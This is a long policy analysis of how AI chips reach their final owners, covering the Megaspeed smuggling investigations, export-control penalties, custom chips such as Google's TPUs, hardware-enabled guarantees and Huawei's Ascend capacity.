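Nvidia's chips often reach their final owner through other companies. A typical chip goes to a server maker, which builds it into a machine with several others. A reseller may buy the machine and sell it to a cloud company, which installs it in a rented building and lets customers use it over the internet. Each company knows its own customer but has to rely on others for information about the rest of the chain.

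| Who handles the chip | What it can normally see | What it may have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Which server maker or large customer received the chip | Who bought the finished server |
| Server maker | Its customer and the end user the customer declared | Whether the declaration is true |
| Reseller | The next buyer and a delivery address | Where the server goes after delivery |
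| Data-centre landlord | The machines in the building and their power use | Who owns the machines and who uses them |
| Cloud company | Its customers' names and payments | Who controls those customers |

A criminal case in Singapore shows how the second row can fail. In February 2025, after an anonymous tip, prosecutors charged three men with fraud. The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025) reports that companies in Singapore received Dell and Supermicro servers and exported them to Malaysia. Singapore's home affairs minister, quoted in Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025), said the authorities did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination.

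In July 2026, prosecutors added charges that included money laundering, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). They also charged four companies, three in the Aperia group and a fourth called Luxuriate Your Life. Caproasia reports that police barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million).

The charges are for fraud because Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Prosecutors allege false representations in the purchase of servers, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the prosecutors are right, the deception took place in a server company's sale to its customer, one step after Nvidia's own sale.

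The Megaspeed investigation ran into the same problem. Singapore's police did not have a single set of sales records, even though one chip designer dominates the market. They wanted information about Supermicro, and the ministry says the company gave them limited cooperation. The police asked US authorities for help in July 2025 and several more times from September, and say they have received little.

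A "no sell" list is little use against small buyers, who can get chips without ever contacting Nvidia. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total and averaged $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips through uncredentialed companies, as part of much larger contracts.

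These shipments are a tiny part of the smuggling if Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about right. At $30,000 each, that many chips would cost almost $20 billion. Most of the trade must then either move in much larger consignments or leave few traces in customs data.

### Nvidia's access to the investigators

YAC News, drawing on Bloomberg and the New York Times, reports that officials told the Commerce investigators in 2025 to clear all contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs BIS. A few weeks earlier, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had called Kessler. The investigators were also ordered not to name Megaspeed in external communications. Commerce has not said who gave the instruction about contact with Nvidia.

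That August, Teter emailed the agents to say Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet and forwarded his emails, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Hours later, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later in 2025, Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Most of this account comes from unnamed officials. Nvidia says Teter was supplying information and helping to stop illegal shipments.

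The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, suggests that the lawyer caused the halt, but the order of events cannot prove this. Commerce may have stopped because prosecutors took over, as they often do when a case begins to look criminal. The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*, citing Bloomberg, reports that prosecutors later demanded information from the company about Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Super Micro products. A subpoena of this kind does not mean that Nvidia is itself a suspect.

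The instruction to the agents is troubling even if it changed nothing. They needed Nvidia's records to learn how many chips Megaspeed had, and they had to go through a political appointee who was also taking calls from Nvidia's lawyer. A small reseller's lawyer would probably not have reached him. According to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Commerce of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate.

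### Huang's testimony and the changes at Nvidia

Megaspeed, a Singapore company spun off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. In 2025, the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips were diverted. A dominant vendor can inspect a customer's data centres and cut off its supply, but it also earns revenue from the customers it checks, so regulators need a way to verify its findings independently.

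Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, though its independent investigation continues. IANS reports that input from senior US officials made the board confident his return posed no risk to national security. This reassurance put the officials in an awkward position, because their government was still pursuing a criminal inquiry into his former customer.

Huang acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers were getting systems with Nvidia chips into China. In his written statement, he said that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" and that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information. He said that "no company alone can stop smuggling", then called for industry and government to work together.

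His assurance about Nvidia's own conduct was narrow. He said he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That could be true even if many chips had reached China. US export regulations set a stricter standard. They define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts. Nvidia knew by May 2025, at the latest, that investigators were asking about Megaspeed.

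The supply chain confirms Huang's point that Nvidia cannot stop smuggling alone, but Nvidia could have known more than it did. Server makers have no other comparable source of chips, so Nvidia could require them to report the serial number and buyer of every machine as a condition of supply. It used the same kind of leverage in November when it made foreign neoclouds adopt Fleet Intelligence.

Nvidia has also reorganised its compliance work. The board has set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, and the company is looking for an outsider to become its first chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. A new vice-president for intelligence and the existing chief security officer will report to Huang. The compliance officer's line to the board is the most useful of these changes if the concern is again about Huang's own ties to a customer.

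Congress is still pursuing the matter. In the transcript published by Hendrix, Senator Tim Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve every document about the affair and asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight". House investigators had scheduled a closed interview with Teter for the day before the hearing. Senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees have opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. In Singapore, police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

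### The remote-access rule

Some of what Megaspeed's critics describe may have been legal. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still use them remotely (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). BIS closed much of that gap with the interim rule it released in mid-November, which took effect on the 19th.

The rule's limit for companies headquartered in China is 12 million TPP, or about 330 Blackwell B200 chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will exceed this limit. Even if each GB300 counts as only one B200, the shipment Megaspeed reportedly received in November 2025 was more than 50 times the limit.

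Morrison Foerster points out that the duty still applies after a chip's first sale. If a Malaysian data centre takes on a large Chinese customer two years later, the change of use can require a licence, even if the chip's current holder had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence for the service or face possible restrictions on future exports. BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

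This puts responsibility closer to the cloud company, which can see who is paying for the compute, but officials have to supervise many more firms. The threshold also leaves some room for evasion, because it applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company could stay under it by renting 300 B200s at each of ten unconnected sites. The company would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could serve finished models to users.

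The rule's implications for Megaspeed's past business are unclear. The Times noted that serving Chinese customers remotely was not necessarily illegal but could be if the operator was acting on behalf of a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable".

### A gatekeeper that profits from the sale

Hard disk drive sales to Huawei are a close parallel to Kraakman's point that wrongdoers seek out a lax gatekeeper. In August 2020 the United States extended its restrictions on sales to Huawei to cover many foreign-made products. Two of the three big makers of hard drives stopped supplying the company. The third, Seagate, became Huawei's only supplier and sold it about $1.1 billion of drives in a little over a year. BIS fined Seagate $300 million in 2023.

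Only Nvidia makes the GB300, so a buyer could not turn to a laxer designer for it. If Nvidia had been able to enforce its refusal throughout the supply chain, Megaspeed would have had nowhere else to buy the chip. Instead, Megaspeed seems to have had several possible sellers, so concentration among chip designers did not prevent it from seeking a laxer reseller.

The Seagate fine also shows why a very profitable gatekeeper is hard to deter. The fine was 27% of the value of the sales, which BIS said was more than twice Seagate's net profit on them. Nvidia, with its margin of about 75%, would still profit from forbidden sales after a 27% fine, even if officials caught every one.

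The law allows larger fines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set the maximum civil penalty at twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum if that is greater. Suppose officials always impose the maximum when they catch a violation, and the vendor keeps its profit. A sale worth V then brings in 0.75V and carries an expected fine of 2V multiplied by the chance of detection, p. Refusing is the more profitable choice only if

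2V × p > 0.75V, so p > 37.5%.

For a vendor with a 55% margin, the chance of detection would need to exceed only 27.5%. Market power raises the margin, so the government needs to do more policing. The calculation leaves out criminal penalties and reputational damage, and it assumes that no lawful customer is waiting for the chips. In June 2025 a lawful customer probably was waiting, which may be why Nvidia could drop Megaspeed so quickly.

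### Calling one large company to account

A large company is at least easy to find. Nvidia has a board, audited accounts and a chief executive whom senators can question in public, and it cannot close its office and reopen under another name. By contrast, none of the six other people in Singapore's Megaspeed investigation has been in the country since the investigation began. The Justice Department says prosecutors have charged 17 people in six other semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Each of those cases had to start with finding the people involved.

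Punishing a large company is harder. Exporters most fear an order cutting them off from trade. When the United States barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in April 2018, ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. It then paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by BIS. A ban on Nvidia's exports would cut off AI chips to allied governments and to American companies' data centres abroad, so no administration is likely to impose one, and Nvidia's lawyers know this. The threat would be much more believable if Nvidia were one of ten equal vendors.

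Officials could still use fines, an outside monitor or conditions on export licences, and the number of open inquiries makes some of these plausible. But the timing so far is discouraging. Commerce already suspected Megaspeed in 2024, and the Times published its investigation in October 2025. Huang's position became untenable only in November 2026, because of an affair. Without the affair, Nvidia might have faced little public pressure over the 50,000 chips missing from its count.

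## Google's TPUs and other custom chips

A threat to cut Nvidia off would be more believable if its customers could get their chips elsewhere. Its largest customers are closest to being able to do so, since they design chips for their own data centres. Google's TPU is by far the biggest of these projects, and in 2026 Google began placing TPUs in other companies' buildings. These projects add vendors, but the fragmentation is mild because all the main designers of custom chips outside China are American, so US law still reaches each of them.

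### Who designs the chips, and with whom

Few companies design a whole AI chip alone. Google designs the TPU's overall architecture. Broadcom, an American chip company, handles the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, so Google in effect buys its own chips from Broadcom, as Epoch AI explains. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* puts Broadcom and a smaller rival, Marvell, at a combined share of roughly 95% of this co-design business.

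| Chip | Design partners | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v7 | Broadcom, MediaTek | 4,614 | about 36,900 | Google's data centres and some customers' |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Marvell | 2,517 | about 20,100 | Amazon's data centres |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Marvell | about 5,000 | about 40,000 | Microsoft's data centres |
| Meta MTIA 400 | Broadcom | 6,000 | about 48,000 | Meta's data centres |
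| OpenAI's first chip | Broadcom | Not published | Unknown | First deployment due by the end of 2026 |

TPP is the measure BIS uses for export limits, and here it is simply the speed multiplied by eight.

Google and Amazon make most custom AI chips. Amazon had deployed more than a million Trainium chips by December 2025, and the AI developer Anthropic was using about 500,000 of them at a single campus in Indiana. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, mainly to run finished models for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI leaves Meta's and Microsoft's chips out of its ownership estimates because the two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon.

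Christopher Cytera of the think tank CEPA argues that the cloud companies want lower costs and more bargaining power, and that their chips will complement Nvidia's instead of replacing them. That fits Microsoft, which has said its Maia chip is not powerful enough to replace Nvidia's GPUs for developing large language models, and Meta, which agreed in February 2026 to buy millions more Nvidia chips. It fits Google less well, because Google trains its own Gemini models on TPUs.

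### TPUs in other companies' data centres

For years, outside customers could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's data centres. *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers as it adds TPU 8tx* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 9 November that customers now included AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities, and that some customers were installing TPUs in their own data centres. In July, Google was still keeping most of its TPUs for itself, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026).

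Other companies are starting to distribute Google's TPUs. Oracle will rent them out from 2027, the first rival cloud to do so, according to Hale's *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'* (2026). Google also sells them through Crux AI, which the investment firm Blackstone backs, and expects to add more distributors, according to *谷歌基础设施负责人：公司预计将建立更多合作伙伴关系来销售其TPU芯片* (2 December 2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Meta already uses TPUs to serve AI models in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. OpenAI plans to buy some, according to the single source cited in The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*.

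Anthropic has made the largest known commitment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds up the figures in the company's filing for its stock-market listing: $161.2 billion in five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom, $114.5 billion for Google Cloud, and perhaps another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. The total is at least $400 billion, though Anthropic does not disclose in the filing how much of the Google Cloud contract is for TPUs.

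Nvidia designs its chips, signs their firmware and makes the first sale. With TPUs, different companies may do these jobs. Google controls the design and the firmware, Broadcom supplies some of the systems, and Oracle and Crux AI will serve some of the users. If the US government wanted to keep TPUs from a company like Megaspeed, it would need all of them to refuse that company as a customer.

Amazon may follow Google, though it is probably well behind. The Japanese site クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026) reported in November that Amazon was also widening the supply of its custom chips. The head of Google Cloud said in September that Google's TPU business was twice the size of the nearest hyperscaler's, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026).

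### What fragmentation does to each tool

Export limits are the form of compute governance least weakened by additional vendors, because they apply to any chip above the threshold, whoever designed it. They also apply to shipments within a company, so Google cannot avoid them by sending TPUs to its own facilities abroad. The TPU v7 has a slightly higher total processing performance (TPP) than Nvidia's B200, and the Microsoft and Meta chips score higher still, so the existing limits already apply to all three.

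It is unclear whether Amazon's Trainium3 qualifies for case-by-case licences to China under the limits BIS set in January 2026 with the H200 in mind. Its TPP of about 20,100 is just within the TPP limit, and its memory bandwidth of 4,900 gigabytes per second is about a quarter below the bandwidth limit. But a chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States at the time. Amazon had been renting out Trainium3 since December 2025, which may not count as a sale.

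Custom chips cause the most difficulty for governance mechanisms built into firmware or silicon. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence doesn't work on TPUs, and only Google can sign TPU firmware, so Google would have to build its own version. For hardware changes, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) roughly estimates that modifying all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Meta plans a new MTIA chip roughly every six months, which would make it harder to modify every design. Google would have fewer designs to modify than its product range suggests, because the four TPU systems it introduced in 2026 use only two.

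Covering vendors after the first brings much smaller returns. If each design cost the $200 million assumed in the earlier hypothetical, covering Nvidia's 65% of compute with one design would cost about $3 million per percentage point, while covering Amazon's 5% would cost about $40 million. Amazon could easily pay that, so money is probably less scarce than the time of the officials and engineers who would have to check each design.

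If a company designs a chip but never sells it, the chip won't appear in that company's sales records. Google does not publish how many TPUs it has, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Broadcom's revenue and the estimated cost of each chip. An official with the power to demand documents could get a much more accurate count, because Broadcom has to invoice Google for the chips. Broadcom and Marvell together should have similar records for almost every American custom chip, so a government that wanted to count custom chips could start with just these two companies.

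Chips that stay with their designer are also easy to find. Amazon's Indiana campus has a planned capacity of 2.2 gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors, and nobody could move half a million chips out of it unnoticed. Amazon also has no obvious reason to smuggle them. This advantage shrinks as Google puts more TPUs in customers' own buildings, where it will need some way to check that they are still there.

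### Counting vendors and counting owners

A government that wants to cover 65%, 83% or 95% of the world's AI compute can work through the companies that design the chips or the companies that own them.

Epoch AI's estimates, charted in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, put shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100-equivalents: 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. Nvidia accounts for 65.6% of the total. Adding Google brings the share to 87%, AMD to 92% and Amazon to 97%. The accumulated stock of chips is similarly concentrated, with Nvidia and Google together at about 85%.

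Ownership is less concentrated at the top. The five hyperscalers held 71% of all compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, Microsoft just under 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, out of roughly 20 million. Reaching 65% of the total therefore takes the four largest owners.

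A government that wanted to cover more than the hyperscalers' share would have to include many more owners. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies hold about 5% of the total, which leaves 24% for owners other than them and the hyperscalers. If each of the next-largest owners had 1%, a government would need 12 of them in addition to the hyperscalers to reach 83%, and every owner outside China to reach 95%.

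| Compute covered | Vendors needed | Owners needed |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1: Nvidia | 4: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta |
| 83% | 2: Nvidia, Google | About 17, if the smaller owners hold 1% each |
| 95% | 4: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Every owner outside China |

Combining the two works better than the table suggests. Epoch AI notes that most of the compute outside the hyperscalers comes from Nvidia chips. If the five hyperscalers reported what they own and Nvidia tracked the chips it supplies to everyone else, six companies could cover more than 90% of the world's compute. The hyperscalers would not have to redesign their chips. Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence is a partial step in this direction.

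These figures will soon be out of date. Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and plans to revisit this as Broadcom begins supplying them to outside customers. The ownership count also doesn't show who uses the chips. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of their compute, so a government that wants to know about a particular training run has to ask the cloud company or the developer.

### A shared root of trust

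Vendors could share part of the security design instead of each building every feature separately. The natural part to share is the root of trust, the small block of circuitry that holds a chip's secret key and measures its firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests building on one of two open-source designs, Caliptra or OpenTitan.

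In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, a block that any of them could put inside its own processors. Google and the British non-profit lowRISC developed OpenTitan, which began as a design for a separate security chip that a manufacturer can mount on the circuit board.

Caliptra uses a chain of secrets. The manufacturer gives each chip its own random secret, S₀. When the chip starts, the block computes a hash of the first piece of firmware, F₁, and combines it with S₀ in a one-way function:

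S₁ = f(S₀, hash(F₁))

The chip uses S₁ to generate the signing key for that stage, and the next piece of firmware produces S₂ from S₁ in the same way. If someone alters F₁, S₁ changes, and so does every later secret. The chip can still sign messages, but not with the approved firmware's key, so an inspector doesn't have to rely on the firmware to identify itself correctly.

If all vendors used the same block, an inspector could check an Nvidia GPU and a TPU with much the same software. Outside engineers could also check the design for flaws, which they can't do with a proprietary one.

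Each vendor would still have to include the block before manufacture, so chips already in use would not benefit. It would also have to wire the block so that no other firmware could start before being measured, issue a certificate for each chip, and publish the correct hashes for its firmware. Even then, the block, like Nvidia's attestation, could not show what the chip was computing.

A shared design also brings back one of the dangers of a single vendor, because a flaw in the common block might affect chips from all four companies. The companies would keep separate keys, however, so someone who stole Nvidia's key could not sign firmware for Google's chips.

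### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious arrangement that uses the kind of separate monitoring processor Ansari describes. This "guarantee processor" would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and handle all traffic between the chip and the outside. It could then sign a claim about a model, for example that a company trained it with fewer than a certain number of operations, without disclosing anything else about the model. The processor's design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it.

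In principle this works for any vendor's chip, because the processor treats the chip as a black box. The difficulty is keeping up with the traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating a byte of data takes about 75 operations, while an H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. Its connection towards the wider network carries up to 128 gigabytes per second, so protecting that traffic would take

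(128 × 10⁹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.5%

of the chip's computing power, or the equivalent in dedicated circuits. The links to neighbouring chips carry 900 gigabytes per second, which would take about 3%. For the traffic between the chip and its memory, the figure is about 11%. A processor closer to the chip sees more but has to work much harder.

Petrie and Aarne therefore favour the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Another company can replace this part, as Amazon already does in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs. A controller with a guarantee processor could encrypt everything the server sends and share the key only with approved machines. Chips outside the approved group could not read the data, which would limit how many chips could train a model together.

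Traffic between GPUs inside an NVL72 bypasses the controller because it travels over Nvidia's own links. One solution is to seal the whole rack and treat it as a single unit. A large enclosure is quicker to design than one fitted around each chip, but it contains more parts that can fail, and opening it for repairs defeats its purpose. The builder could include spare chips instead of repairing failed ones. Spares work better in Nvidia's racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than with Google's TPUs, which form a grid in which a dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

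How strong the enclosure must be depends on the rule. Seals and cameras that reveal tampering to an inspector may be enough to verify what a company has already done. A binding limit on future use needs an enclosure that responds to tampering, for example by permanently disabling the chip when a fine conducting mesh is broken. Petrie and Aarne think state-backed attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

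The plan reduces the need for Nvidia's cooperation but doesn't remove it. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode blocked outside devices from reading a GPU's memory directly, and the plan would have required Nvidia to change that. The hyperscalers would also face a large bill for replacing their own network hardware. A government that chose this route to avoid depending on Nvidia would depend more on Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

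A much simpler check may come first, based on the central processor (CPU) that manages a group of AI chips. The CPU can contain a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that signs a record of the software it loads. Google's new TPU 8tx system uses AMD's CPUs to protect confidential data, according to the Japanese site ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、AI用「TPU 8tx／8i Max」発表 AMD製CPUで機密保護* (2026). Nvidia's early version of confidential computing also relied on CPUs from AMD or Intel. The same kind of check could therefore work for several brands of AI chip, and it would rely heavily on AMD and Intel.

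Petrie and Aarne consider this quick to deploy and possibly good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to cheat. It is weaker against a sophisticated opponent with physical access to the machine. It also produces evidence only about work run in the protected mode, and it can't stop anyone from running other work outside that mode.

### Allies, rivals and a company that does everything

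More vendors could give regulators allies. Amazon and Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act against Nvidia, but as customers who wanted to get chips sooner. As chip designers, they might also back technical rules that they already meet. Google might welcome a rule requiring confidential computing, and Nvidia might welcome one modelled on Fleet Intelligence. There is no public evidence that either company has lobbied for such a rule. Even without an ally, officials could check one company's claims against the other's products.

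The vendors would probably unite on other rules. None of them wants to sell a chip that a government can switch off remotely, and there are few enough of them to make joint lobbying easy. Google's interests may also move closer to Nvidia's as Google sells more chips. A hyperscaler that only uses chips loses little when the government restricts exports, and may gain if more supply stays at home. Once it sells chips to foreign data centres, the same restriction costs it revenue. So the spread of TPUs weakens Nvidia commercially, but export-control officials could lose some support as a result.

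Google also differs from Nvidia in that it designs chips, rents them out and develops some of the most advanced AI models. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, is that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, uses slightly under half of the company's compute, or more than 2 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Google also supplies chips to Anthropic and Meta, which compete with it to build better models.

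Google is a poor gatekeeper for its own AI work because a gatekeeper, in Kraakman's sense, has to be a third party. Google or Broadcom can refuse to supply Anthropic with more TPUs, but DeepMind is part of the company that supplies it. Nvidia, by contrast, is separate from most of the laboratories that train on its chips, so its sales records are evidence from outside those laboratories.

An integrated company may also have more influence over limits on training. If officials ask whether on-chip metering would slow a large training run, Google can answer as the designer of the chip, the operator of the data centre and the developer of the model, and it has a commercial interest in each role. Few outsiders could contradict Google when TPUs were only in its own buildings. Officials can now also ask the nearly 100 customers that use TPUs, some of which run the hardware themselves.

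Still, Google is more exposed to government pressure than a company that only sells chips. American courts ruled in 2024 that it had illegally monopolised internet search, and in 2025 that it had done the same in parts of online advertising. Governments can reward or punish Google through its many businesses, but those businesses also give it more reasons to employ lobbyists, so it is hard to predict whether they increase or reduce its political power overall.

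### Competition policy

Competition authorities could speed up the fragmentation. French officials searched Nvidia's offices in September 2023. The US Justice Department took the lead on examining the company in 2024, reportedly over concerns that Nvidia made it hard to switch suppliers and penalised buyers who also used rivals' chips. Nvidia has said that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whichever product suits them. In December 2024, China opened a case over Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox, and in September 2025 its regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's anti-monopoly law.

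OpenAI began renting Google's TPUs in 2025. According to Parekh, it then made a new deal with Nvidia and afterwards said it had no current plans to use TPUs. Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, and in August 2026 it agreed to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for an Ohio data-centre project built entirely on Nvidia chips. Helping a customer to borrow is not illegal in itself, but a smaller chip company could not match the offer. OpenAI reportedly plans to buy TPUs, which suggests that even this much financial support does not ensure that a customer uses only Nvidia's chips.

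*Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield and Hua, 2023) argues that compute suits competition enforcement for much the same reasons that Sastry and colleagues give for compute governance. Remedies are also much easier to apply to compute than to talented staff, who can leave. An authority could split a cloud company into two with similar numbers of data centres, or make a supplier give competitors access to its chips. The OECD's 2025 study of competition in AI infrastructure treats chips and cloud services as parts of one supply chain.

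The main example in the paper is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, the British company whose processor designs much of the industry licenses. Nvidia promised to keep Arm neutral, but the European Commission considered the promises inadequate and opened an in-depth investigation. The US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's competition authority also opposed the deal, and Nvidia abandoned it in February 2022. The failed deal is strong evidence that governments can stop Nvidia when it needs their permission. It is weaker evidence that they can curb the market power Nvidia already has, since an authority would have to prove that the company had abused it, which can take years.

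Competition law could also hinder shared security designs. Belfield and Hua include possible agreements on hardware security among their competition law examples. If Nvidia, AMD and Google agreed on a common root of trust, a smaller vendor might complain that they had written the standard to exclude it. A design open to anyone would make that complaint less persuasive, as would a standard set by a government.

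Whether more competition would weaken government control over compute depends on which firms gain market share. Suppose Nvidia's share of new compute fell by 20 percentage points, from about 66% to 46%. If Google took all of it, Nvidia and Google together would still supply 87%, and a government would still need two vendors to cover 83% and four to cover 95%. If ten new firms took 2% each, it would need about seven vendors to cover 83% and 13 to cover 95%.

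Nvidia would lose bargaining power either way, because a government or a large customer could more easily consider doing without it. In a shortage, that loss might take time to matter, since Nvidia's rivals depend on the same factories and could not quickly replace its chips. If Google took all 20 points, its share of new compute would be about 42%, almost as large as Nvidia's, and Google also owns a cloud business and one of the leading AI laboratories.

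## Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips, has little reason to obey US export law, unlike the American designers of custom chips. In 2019 the US government put it on the Entity List, a register of companies that suppliers need a licence to serve, and has since cut it off from most American technology, so further penalties from BIS would do it little harm. Huawei is a far smaller vendor than Google, but its growth is a harder test for the chokepoint argument, because a government can supervise a few vendors only if they answer to it.

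### How much computing power Huawei supplies

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's figures are 4.5 million and 5.9 million. The gap in computing capacity is much wider, because the average Nvidia chip of 2026 has between six and seven times the rated capacity of the average Ascend:

Huawei: 1.5 million × 0.59 ≈ 0.88 million H100-equivalents

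Nvidia: 5.9 million × 3.9 ≈ 23 million H100-equivalents

Huawei's output is therefore a little under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range.

Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that over the previous year Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, measured by rated speed. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has also said that Ascend's market share is higher than Nvidia's, according to Huxiu, but he relied on Huawei's own data and gave no figure. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) names Alibaba, Cambricon and Hygon as other Chinese designers with a growing role. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

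Epoch AI estimates that China as a whole owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. That is about 1 million of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Adding the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 would raise China's share to about 8%, and adding the highest estimate, 1.6 million, to about 13%.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it runs 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

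Horinger has 170 megawatts for its AI computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and Colossus 2 has about 946, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Horinger therefore has 18% of Colossus 2's power but 7% of its compute, so Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much rated compute from each megawatt.

Cottier and Bye worked mainly from satellite images and public documents. They counted the cooling units on each building's roof to estimate how much power it could use, and looked for blurred fans and water vapour to see whether it was running. They then estimated the number of chips from the power and from Huawei's probable sales. Their 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

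Even 7% of Colossus 2 is enough for a serious training run. The US executive order of 2023, now revoked, required companies to report any run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A 910C rates at about 0.76 of an H100, or some 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If training achieves 30% of that, the run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (750 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 3,600) ≈ 123 million chip-hours.

With 105,000 chips, Horinger could finish the training run in about seven weeks. The largest training runs have probably grown well past that size since 2023, so this doesn't mean Huawei has caught up with American companies. But a government concerned with what a model can do, rather than who leads, can't ignore a vendor just because its share is 4%.

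### Capacity on paper and capacity in use

A chip reaches its rated speed only if its arithmetic circuits never wait for data. All chips fall short of this, and Ascends probably fall further short than Nvidia's, partly because CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, is far less mature. Epoch AI reports that when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

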